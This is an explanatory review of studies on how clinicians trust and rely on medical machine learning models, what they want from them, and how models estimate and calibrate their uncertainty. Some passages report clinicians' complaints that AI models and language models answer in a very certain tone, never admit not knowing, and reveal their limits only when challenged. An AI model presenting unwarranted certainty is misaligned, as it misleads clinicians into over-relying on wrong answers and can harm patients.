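# Clinicians' trust in machine learning models, and the case for models that express their own uncertainty

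## Why should a clinician's trust vary from case to case?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. Older systems apply rules that a person wrote, such as a warning when two prescribed drugs interact. Developers instead fit machine learning models to many past records, images or texts, then use them to produce answers for new patients. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic record systems in 2024, according to a data brief from ASTP (2025), the federal government's health technology office. Every such model is wrong about some patients, and its wrong answers often look the same on the screen as its right ones. Many doctors, nurses, pharmacists and psychologists therefore want models to show how certain each answer is, and researchers have started to test whether that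 helps them.

Models differ widely in what they show the user. Some give a risk score, a number that represents how likely an event is. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US record-system company Epic Systems, scores a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that an infection can set off, from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. With the alarm threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, so most alarms were false. That threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would have set off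 the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

In dermatology, an image classifier takes a photograph of a skin lesion and labels it "benign" or "malignant", often with a percentage. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cite several studies that found such classifiers as accurate as dermatologists.

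OpenEvidence, a US company, runs a platform where a language model answers clinicians' medical questions in free text. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA that counted 952,008 US clinicians who sent the platform about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where a clinician is worst placed to notice a mistake. The study measured use, not whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for the company.

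### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's belief that they can depend on the model, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales or interviews. Reliance is the user's behaviour, whether they follow the model's advice or set it aside. Trust and reliance do not always match. A nurse may doubt an alarm and act on it anyway because the ward's protocol requires it, and a physician may think highly of a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the advice at the right moments.

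Because some of a model's advice is wrong, a hospital should want appropriate reliance rather than simply more reliance. Appropriate reliance means that the clinician follows the model when it is right and disregards it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, or automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

Measuring this takes some care. If a clinician already had the right answer and the model agreed, a count of correct final decisions credits the clinician with good reliance where there may have been none at all. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer, and look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper on how people judge their own competence, sets out the two measures in common use; *Knowing About Knowing* (2023)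 takes them from earlier work. In words, they are:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the user switched from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ all cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was correct
- relative self-reliance = cases where the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong

A user with perfect judgment scores 100% on both measures. Someone who never follows the model's advice scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who always follows it scores the reverse, so neither score means much without the other.

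### Both errors occur

Küper and colleagues used these measures on 223 dermatologists, mostly members of the German professional association. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI rating and could move the slider again. There was no working AI behind it. The researchers made up the advice, chose 5 of the 24 images at random for wrong ratings, and told the participants that the system was 80% accurate. Where the dermatologist and the advice disagreed, the cases fell out like this:

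| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (underreliance) | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (overreliance) | 82 |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 139 of 1,384, or 10.04%, and relative self-reliance was 487 of 569, or 85.6%. The high self-reliance seems to reflect a general reluctance to change answers more than skill at spotting bad advice, because the dermatologists also rarely switched when the advice was right. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 14.4% of the time and a wrong answer for right advice 10.04% of the time, so by this measure they yielded slightly more readily to bad advice. A finer measure in the same study, how far they moved the slider toward the advice, showed the opposite, but the difference was very small. The gains and losses nearly cancelled,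 so accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Following the advice every time would have given 79%.

The scoring probably exaggerates the underreliance, because Küper and colleagues counted any slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who moved the slider from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had given the advice considerable weight but was still counted as rejecting it.

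Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system switched to correct advice more often, but they also abandoned their own correct answers more often. A general rise in trust therefore reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

Radiologists have shown the opposite habit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience protected them only partly.

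Nurses have overrelied too, and one experiment shows the gap between their trust and their reliance. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short patient descriptions each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of them (374 of 748). They rejected about one in six correct ones (112 of 680), though that count includes 26 cases with no recorded decision. These averages do not prove that any individual noticed an error and accepted it anyway. The test was also unrealistic, because no hospital would knowingly buy a system that is wrong more often than right.

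It is not settled why the dermatologists resisted the advice and the nurses gave way to it. Choudhury and colleagues point to the difference between specialists and generalists. The order of events may also matter, because the dermatologists had to commit to a judgment before they saw any advice and the nurses did not.

Both errors also appear in the wider literature. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians. Wrong advice lowered performance in nine of the ten studies that examined its effect. The review also describes a trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot diagnosed no better than physicians without one, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. In two real deployments, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with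 their first judgment, and patient outcomes did not change. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for trust that fits the model's merits.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians could work out those merits by watching what happens to their patients. It reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI label marked half of the patients as "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. In both experiments, the labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70%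 recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

The physicians followed the labels in both.

| | Patients treated: high / low label | Drug's rated effectiveness (0–100): high / low label | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 89% / 56% | 69.5 / 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 | 78% / 37% | 67.6 / 47.2 | 0 |

Part of the problem may be the evidence the physicians created through their own treatment choices. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. Trust again did not predict behaviour. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable followed its labels no more closely than the others did.

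Deferring to the label was defensible in this setting. The disease was unfamiliar, the instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the system, and Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. Their earlier experiments on members of the public found the same pattern without presenting the labels as AI-based, so the effect may occur with labels of any origin. Still, participants could see the recoveries on the screen and should have based their ratings of the drug on them.

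### What confidence in each case could add

If outcomes are a poor guide to how much to trust a model, and raising or lowering trust across all cases only trades one kind of error for another, then the clinician needs information about the case at hand. The obvious candidate is the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer.

Suppose a model and a clinician each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. The model is right on 95% of the first 50 and 55% of the other 50, perhaps because the second group's scans are blurred or their records are incomplete. The clinician is right on 70% of each group.

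| Policy | First 50 patients | Other 50 patients | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Always follow the model | 47.5 | 27.5 | 75 |
| Follow the model only where its confidence exceeds 70% | 47.5 | 35 | 82.5 |

A clinician who knows only that the model is 75% accurate overall can do no better than follow it every time and accept 25 wrong answers in 100 patients. With confidence for each case, the clinician can follow the model for the first 50 patients and their own judgment for the rest. This gets 7.5 more patients the right diagnosis without any change to the model's answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the baseline as the best that either party achieves alone, and the benchmark as what the best combination of the two would achieve. Here the baseline is 75, and the benchmark is 82.5 if the clinician's and the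 model's mistakes are independent.

This still falls short of perfectly appropriate reliance. If the clinician and the model made independent mistakes, at least one of them would be right on 92.5 patients, and a clinician who could always tell which one would get all of those right. Confidence only separates cases where the model is more likely to be right from cases where it is less likely to be, so it doesn't identify individual errors.

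The gain depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail. The first is that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If the model also showed 90% confidence for the second group, while still being right on only 55% of it, the clinician would follow it in every case and be back at 75, but would feel surer of the wrong answers.

Clinicians must also know their own accuracy. A clinician who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 97% never follows the model and stays at 70%, while one who believes it is 50% always follows the model and reaches 75%. *Knowing About Knowing* found that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance, as it does for the first clinician. The evidence on whether the dermatologists knew their own accuracy is mixed. They were more confident when they were right, but some of that link comes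 from the scoring, because Küper and colleagues measured confidence by the position of the slider and counted the middle as wrong. Confidence also rose with years of experience, but accuracy did not.

The remaining assumption, that the clinician does equally well in both groups, is the one most likely to fail in a hospital, because a blurred scan is hard for the clinician as well as the model. Suppose the clinician is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, still 70% on average. The model is now more accurate than the clinician in both groups, and always following it gets 75 cases right. A clinician who keeps to the 70% rule gets 47.5 right in the first group and 25 in the second, for a total of 72.5, which is worse than ignoring the model's confidence and always following the model.

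## What do clinicians say they want from a model, and why?

Showing a model's confidence in each case will do little for clinicians who don't want to see it. Most of what researchers know about what clinicians want comes from interviews. Some clinicians ask how sure a model is, but more ask for other things, usually the variables behind a prediction or evidence that the model works on patients like theirs. Clinicians' reasons for wanting to see uncertainty are also less clear than the researchers' recommendations suggest.

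### Who asked about uncertainty

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the clinicians to imagine a machine learning tool in their own department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm that warned a patient was about to go into cardiac arrest when they had suspected nothing, and the emergency clinicians imagined software that classed a patient who looked well as high-risk.

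These clinicians cared more about whether a tool was repeatedly right about their own patients than about its overall accuracy. They saw a certainty score as a kind of explanation that complements the prediction, and they suggested that the software alert them only when the score was very high.

Tonekaboni and colleagues then divided uncertainty by its source. Model uncertainty arises when the model has learned too little about similar cases, and data uncertainty arises when the patient's data are noisy, incomplete or ambiguous. Clinicians cannot tell from a single certainty score which kind is present, although the sensible response differs. For example, repeating a blood test may fill a gap in the patient's record, but it will not help if the model has learned too little about a rare disease.

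Seven years later, some intensive care staff still make the request. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will deteriorate, and lists the three main factors behind each prediction. Six of the 14 wanted to see the level of certainty and the potential for bias. One doctor asked for "not just a score but some idea of how confident the system is", perhaps as a confidence interval (a range of plausible values around an estimate). A 30% risk of deterioration could be 30% give or take 3 points, or give or take 25, and a doctor might reasonably act differently in the two cases.

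For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts, who develop medical models or bring them into use, wanted an uncertainty band to show clinicians when the model was handling an unusual case. The clinicians talked more about who was in the training data and about performance figures they could act on. They had trouble basing treatment decisions on the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who will have an event from those who won't. One clinician could work out what such a measure meant each time, but still couldn't say whether a given value was good.

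Clinicians in another Dutch study did bring up uncertainty. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians for half an hour each, from fields including general practice, surgery, cancer care and psychology. The interviewer presented three methods of explaining a prediction with a toy example, then asked what a good explanation should be like. Although no scripted question mentioned uncertainty, some interviewees said that seeing how certain the model is would make a prediction more trustworthy and help them decide how to use it.

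Pathologists asked mostly about the model as a whole. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 of them before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations in advance, what its developers had optimised it for, and its medical point of view. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, later explained that this point of view meant whose diagnoses the model had learned from and whether it leaned toward severe or lenient grades. Their list of what the pathologists had asked for does not include the model's confidence in an individual case.

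### The reasons

Clinicians seem to want to know when to check a model's work. Röber and colleagues' interviewees gave this as a reason for showing certainty. The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study had the same need, but they asked instead how the model performed on the kinds of tissue they themselves found hard, such as crushed samples, so that they could decide when to rely on it and when to rely on themselves. Standard accuracy figures did not help them because they did not know how accurate they themselves were on the same cases.

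The team therefore gave the pathologists a rule: if they were hesitating between the lowest grade of prostate cancer and the next one up, and the assistant chose the lower, they should consider its suggestion carefully. Pathologists tend to mistake the lowest grade for the next one up, and the model was good at telling the two apart. After a trial of the assistant, 17 pathologists gave feedback, and nine mentioned the rule. With the assistant's help, those nine had graded with 78% accuracy, against 72% for the other eight. Without the assistant, the two groups were about level, at 71% and 69%. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that attentive pathologists get more out of an assistant. Still, the rule gave pathologists a reason to look twice at certain cases without anyone having to display the model's confidence.

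Mingels' AI experts proposed a more forceful option, a pop-up whenever a clinician used a model on a patient outside its intended population. They thought it would be even safer for the software to block such use. The clinicians disagreed among themselves, and some expected to tire of the pop-ups or ignore them. One argued that an age limit is a matter for clinical judgment, because some people in their sixties are frailer than others in their seventies.

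Clinicians also want fewer false alarms. Many of the Toronto clinicians brought up alarm fatigue, the weariness that comes from having to respond to constant alerts, and feared that prediction tools would make it worse. Their proposal to alert only when the model's confidence is very high was meant to address this. The Australian clinicians also warned that too many false positives would reduce their trust. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), a field study of a heart and chest surgery intensive care unit, one participant promised to log in at every alert if the critical ones came about once a week and proved reliable.

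Clinicians who want fewer alarms do not necessarily want to see any uncertainty, since the software can filter the alarms out of sight. But a stricter threshold removes some true alarms along with the false ones, so some patients are missed. The pathologists minded a missed tumour much more than a false alarm, because they could review and correct whatever the assistant marked but might never look again at what it had passed over. Cai and colleagues therefore retuned the model to miss fewer tumours, even if it raised more false alarms. A hospital cannot apply the Toronto proposal to every task, and experiments are needed to show what happens when a model withholds its uncertain predictions.

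There is less evidence on justifying a decision to other people. The Toronto clinicians saw explanations, by which they usually meant the variables behind a prediction, as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, which suggests that it would serve the same purpose, though none of the clinicians quoted by Tonekaboni and colleagues makes that connection. An Australian doctor predicted that such tools would become "bargaining chips" within the clinical team, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. An alert marked "92% certain" would presumably be more persuasive than one without a score, whether or not the score was reliable.

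One of the Dutch clinicians worried about responsibility for errors, because a doctor can trust a device and still have to answer for the decision. The clinician asked how one can "feel okay with that responsibility when it's not your own thought". Röber and colleagues treat this as a new angle on trust and do not connect it to uncertainty. Four other interviewees were not worried that AI would come between them and their patients, because they expected to stay in charge of the decision.

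Other clinicians insist on that control. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a survey and interview study in acute care, participants repeatedly asked for the power to override a recommendation. One nurse trusted AI only halfway and still worked through the reasoning for each patient. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (2026), a review of interview studies, reports with high confidence that clinicians want to keep control of AI systems and understand how they function. A certainty score would give these clinicians a reason to override the model in some cases and not in others. But a doctor who follows an answer marked 55% certain, or overrules one marked 95%, may find that choice hard to defend if the patient comes to harm.

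Some clinicians complain that AI never seems unsure. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," said a radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Physicians in that study objected that AI tends to produce an answer even where they would stay undecided or keep several diagnoses open. German trainees in general practice similarly reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) that a language model can answer in a very certain tone, and that its limitations come out only when the user challenges it. One trainee felt less uncertain when the model came up with the same idea, but suspected that this sense of security was false.

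The Toronto clinicians assumed that no model would predict perfectly, and Tonekaboni and colleagues report that acknowledging this makes a tool more trustworthy. The pathologists in *Hello AI* compared getting to know the assistant with getting to know a colleague whom they might ask for a second opinion. It seems reasonable to infer that clinicians expect any honest adviser to be unsure at times. A model that occasionally answers "I don't know" would address the radiologist's complaint, but the Australian doctor's request calls for a measure of confidence beside every score.

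### Leading questions and small samples

Röber and colleagues later summarised the Toronto study by Tonekaboni and colleagues as finding that a certainty score should accompany the model's output. That goes further than the original study, in which clinicians saw such a score as a kind of explanation. The interviewers had a scripted question about whether knowing the model's confidence in a specific prediction would affect the clinician's reaction, so at least some of the clinicians' views on certainty were probably prompted by that question. Tonekaboni and colleagues do not say how many clinicians favoured a certainty score, and none of their printed quotations mentions one.

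Röber and colleagues make a similar shift within their own paper. In the results, they report that interviewees raised uncertainty but don't say how many did, though they give counts for many of their other findings. In the discussion, they write that "many" interviewees wanted a certainty score.

Prompting is hard to avoid in this kind of research. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) also included questions about confidence and uncertainty in its interviews with Danish psychologists, who were trying out a prototype. The problem with prompting is that few people will turn down a certainty score when nobody asks them to give up screen space or time for it. The Toronto interviewers finished by asking which of the options would be most useful in the imagined emergency, which is a better question, but their paper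 contains no tally of the answers.

The samples are too small to show how common any wish is. Six of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants is 43%, but even if the 14 had been a random sample of intensive care staff, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 67%. They were not a random sample, because the researchers began with their own clinical collaborators and asked for further names. Interviewers usually want to find out what kinds of things people say rather than how many people say them, and a dozen conversations can be enough for that.

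Many participants also knew more about AI than the average clinician. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose people who were familiar with machine learning tools and followed developments in the field. Röber and colleagues suspect that people with strong opinions were more likely to accept their invitation. Mingels invited 26 clinicians, and the eight who took part had all already come across AI tools at work. Familiarity with AI could bias the results in either direction. Someone who knows that a model produces probabilities may be quicker to ask for them, whereas many of Mingels' clinicians seemed to lack the technical knowledge to say fully what they needed. The fact that they did not ask for uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that they would have no use for it.

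Most of these studies didn't give clinicians a working tool. The Toronto clinicians saw no software, and Mingels' participants reviewed sample documents that described a model. Rahman and colleagues used a realistic prototype, but they chose scenarios in which every prediction was correct. Their participants never had to decide whether to believe a wrong alert, which is when a measure of certainty should matter most. The pathologists in *Hello AI* did see real predictions, and theirs is the only study in which the list of requests doesn't include the model's confidence in the individual case. One study of one task can't show that clinicians lose interest in this information once they use a working tool, but it gives some reason to be cautious about the requests in the other studies.

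### Uncertainty beside the other requests

Rahman and colleagues counted how many participants raised each point, which makes a rough ranking possible.

| What the clinician raised | Clinicians (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Useful data such as trends in vital signs, not routine figures | 10 |
| The patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Evidence that the tool works and is clinically useful | 9 |
| Simple, short explanations that the user can skip | 7 |
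| Certainty of the prediction and its potential for bias | 6 |
| Clear graphics with little text | 5 |
| Colour coding | 3 |

Uncertainty ranks in the middle by number of mentions, and even that may overstate clinicians' interest in it. The researchers put certainty and bias under one heading, so fewer than six people may have asked about certainty itself. The counts also show only how many people mentioned a point at least once, not how much they wanted it.

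The Toronto clinicians clearly valued knowing the variables behind a prediction more than knowing its certainty. All ten wanted to understand which clinical features the model relied on, so they could compare its reasoning with their own and decide whether to order more tests or see the patient again. One junior doctor said they would give a bare number less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. Similarly, in the acute care survey, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights.

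Clinicians ask almost as often for evidence that the model works locally. One Australian doctor would trust a tool sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in the same type of hospital with similar electronic systems. Five of the nine Dutch clinicians who discussed validation with Röber and colleagues called it extremely important and difficult. About half of all the study's interviewees also asked, unprompted, about the model's background, such as what data its developers had used and how they had tested it. About a third of those asked about trust needed only testing and official approval, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing when someone last checked it.

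Other clinicians want to try the tool before they judge it. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, showed 12 health professionals and 4 students a tutorial about an AI system for stroke rehabilitation. The participants were not satisfied with conventional performance scores and asked for benchmarks to compare them with, an account of the practical benefits, and repeated trials in which they could give feedback, because that is how they learn to trust a colleague. Eleven of the 14 Australian participants likewise expected their trust to depend on repeated use and on seeing how the predictions turned out.

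Several of these requests are indirectly about uncertainty. One of Mingels' clinicians wondered whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer, in which the disease has reached nearby lymph nodes, would also suit a patient at N2, where it has spread further. Another wanted to know how many patients were in the training data to judge how reliable the model was. Both were trying to estimate model uncertainty themselves, by asking whether the model had learned enough about patients like theirs. The Toronto clinicians were trying to estimate data uncertainty when they asked to be told if a model had not used part of a patient's history.

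An automatic certainty score could spare clinicians some of this work, but they would still need the background information, because a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty for patients unlike those in its training data. A third clinician in Mingels' study gave pregnancy as an example of a limit that doctors lose sight of in daily practice. If the training data left out pregnant women, a doctor who knows this has good reason to distrust the model's answer for a pregnant patient, even when the screen shows 95% certainty.

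## How does a model estimate its own uncertainty?

Most models that classify patients already produce something that looks like a certainty score. A neural network passes a patient's data through layers of simple calculations tuned on past cases and ends with a raw score for each possible diagnosis. A formula called softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the software can show the largest as "92% certain". Softmax produces such percentages for any input, even an image unrelated to medicine, and does not ensure that they match how often the model is right. Developers therefore have to compare the percentages with what happened to real patients, and often have to correct them or estimate uncertainty in some other way.

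### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks. The researchers traced about half of the model's uncertainty to one entry in his record, "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who looked at the case said that one must also know how much he smokes. People who smoke two cigarettes a day have the same entry as people who smoke forty, and some of them have cancer while others do not. This is called data uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional variable can remove it, whereas adding more records with the same yes-or-no entry would not.

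Suppose the hospital then runs the model on a 19-year-old woman, but nearly everyone in the training data was over 50. Her record may be complete and her tests accurate, but the model has learned from too few people like her. The resulting uncertainty is called model uncertainty, and training on more young patients would reduce it.

*A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) describes data uncertainty and model uncertainty in clinical terms. Data uncertainty is high where diagnoses overlap, either because all of a patient's features fall between two diseases or because some features suggest one disease and some the other. Model uncertainty is high for outliers, who are patients with few similar cases on record. An outlier is not always hard to classify, since an extreme blood result may indicate the right disease even more clearly.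 Both kinds of uncertainty are high when an outlier also has conflicting features.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Once the hospital starts to record how much people smoke, a model can use that information to reduce part of what was data uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have used the two labels for several mathematically different quantities, and that two categories are too few. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* suggests that clinicians may find it easier to interpret a distinction between missing and conflicting evidence.

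### Measuring calibration

A risk model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a risk of 30%, about 30% have the event. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, often ten of them, and compares the average prediction in each bin with what happened:

- expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (patients in the bin ÷ all patients) × |average predicted risk in the bin − share of the bin's patients who had the event|

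Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 0.8, and 60 of them have the event. It gives another 100 a risk of 0.3, and 30 of them have it. The predicted risk is 0.2 too high for the first group and matches the observed rate in the second, so the error, which is the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The Brier score works patient by patient, without bins:

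- Brier score = average over all patients of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

Lower is better for both measures, but they can disagree. The table scores three sets of predictions for the same 200 patients.

| Predicted risks | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for the first 100, 0.3 for the others | 0.10 | 0.245 |
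| 0.6 for the first 100, 0.3 for the others | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.45 for everyone | 0 | 0.2475 |

A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but a clinician learns nothing from it about an individual patient. Its failure to distinguish between patients worsens its Brier score but not its calibration error.

Averages within a bin can also hide large errors. Suppose the first 100 patients were 50 men, of whom 45 had the event, and 50 women, of whom 15 did. A predicted risk of 0.6 has no calibration error for the group as a whole, but it is 30 percentage points too low for the men and 30 too high for the women.

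*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures and lists a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, among the few results that every evaluation should report. Many developers do not report one. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, cites a review in which fewer than 4% of healthcare machine learning studies explicitly addressed uncertainty.

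### Recalibration

The easiest repair is to correct the model's predictions without changing the model itself. A developer runs the finished model on patients whose data were not used in training and whose outcomes are known, fits a curve that maps the predicted risks to the observed rates, and uses it to correct every later prediction. In the example above, the curve would change each 0.8 to 0.6 and leave each 0.3 unchanged.

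The methods differ in the shape of the curve they fit. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, which needs little data but can fit badly. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never goes down, which is more flexible but can follow chance patterns when there are few patients. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number before the softmax step, which makes the predictions either all more extreme or all less extreme.

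Eniolade tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression on five models that detect chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in India. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error of the worst model from 0.345 to 0.022. Platt scaling also reduced that model's error, but it raised another model's error from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suspects that the second model's scores did not rise steadily with the true risk, but this seems inconsistent with the model ranking every sick patient in the test above every healthy one. Eniolade fitted both methods on only 60 patients and tested them on 61, so all of these figures are imprecise.

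Recalibration cannot single out an unusual patient. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* notes that temperature scaling, a recalibration method, applies a uniform correction and adds no information about the individual case. If the model gives a typical 70-year-old and the 19-year-old the same score of 0.8, both scores become 0.6 after recalibration.

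### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several models for the same task, each from a different random starting point and sometimes on a different part of the data. Each model makes a prediction for the new patient. The average of these predictions is the ensemble's answer, and their spread is a measure of model uncertainty. The training data should constrain the predictions to be similar for common kinds of patient but allow them to differ for rare ones.

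Researchers often calculate the spread with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 when the probability is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. They take the entropy of the average prediction as total uncertainty, the average of the members' own entropies as data uncertainty, and the difference between the two as model uncertainty. With four networks and two patients, the calculation looks like this:

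| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| The four predicted risks | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data uncertainty | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Model uncertainty | 0 | 0.71 |

A screen that showed only the average would display a 50% risk for both patients. For patient A, the networks all estimate a risk of about 50%, which suggests that the record contains too little information to predict the outcome. For patient B, some networks estimate a risk near 0% and others near 100%, which suggests that the training data contained little relevant information.

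Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Many developers train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off when the network is in use, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so the same patient gets a slightly different prediction on every run. The developer runs the patient's data through the network many times and treats the results like the votes of an ensemble. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* tried between 10 and 200 runs and settled on 100.

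The extra computing matters less when a clinician uses the model than when a developer builds it. In Wang and colleagues' timings, a single network took about 0.001 seconds per case, an ensemble 0.010 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.012. But a developer has to train every network in an ensemble, which is slow when training one takes days.

Recent medical tests give mixed support for the extra effort. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared methods on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets, covering three eye diseases. They also tried test-time augmentation, which runs one network on slightly altered copies of the same photograph, for example rotated or with changed colours, and averages the results. For a general-purpose image network, the expected calibration errors were:

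| Method | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.257 | 0.045 | 0.171 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 0.264 | 0.044 | 0.175 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.270 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Altered copies, 20 runs | 0.183 | 0.063 | 0.059 |

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble changed almost nothing. Altered copies helped considerably with two diseases and did slight harm with the other. When Jebeli and colleagues applied the same method to a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal photographs, the network became much worse at separating patients with macular degeneration from those without it. A network trained with a method meant to improve calibration had the worst calibration of all, with errors from 0.165 to 0.350. The researchers conclude that no method is best across all diseases and networks, and that a hospital cannot assume a method that worked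 for glaucoma will work for diabetes.

They also checked whether each method assigned more uncertainty to its wrong answers than to its right ones. On this test, the spread of the ensemble's predictions did worse than the network's plain softmax confidence in all nine combinations of disease and network. But the ensemble's five members shared the same image-processing layers and differed only in the last layer, so their predictions could differ only a little. Dropout also applied only to that last layer.

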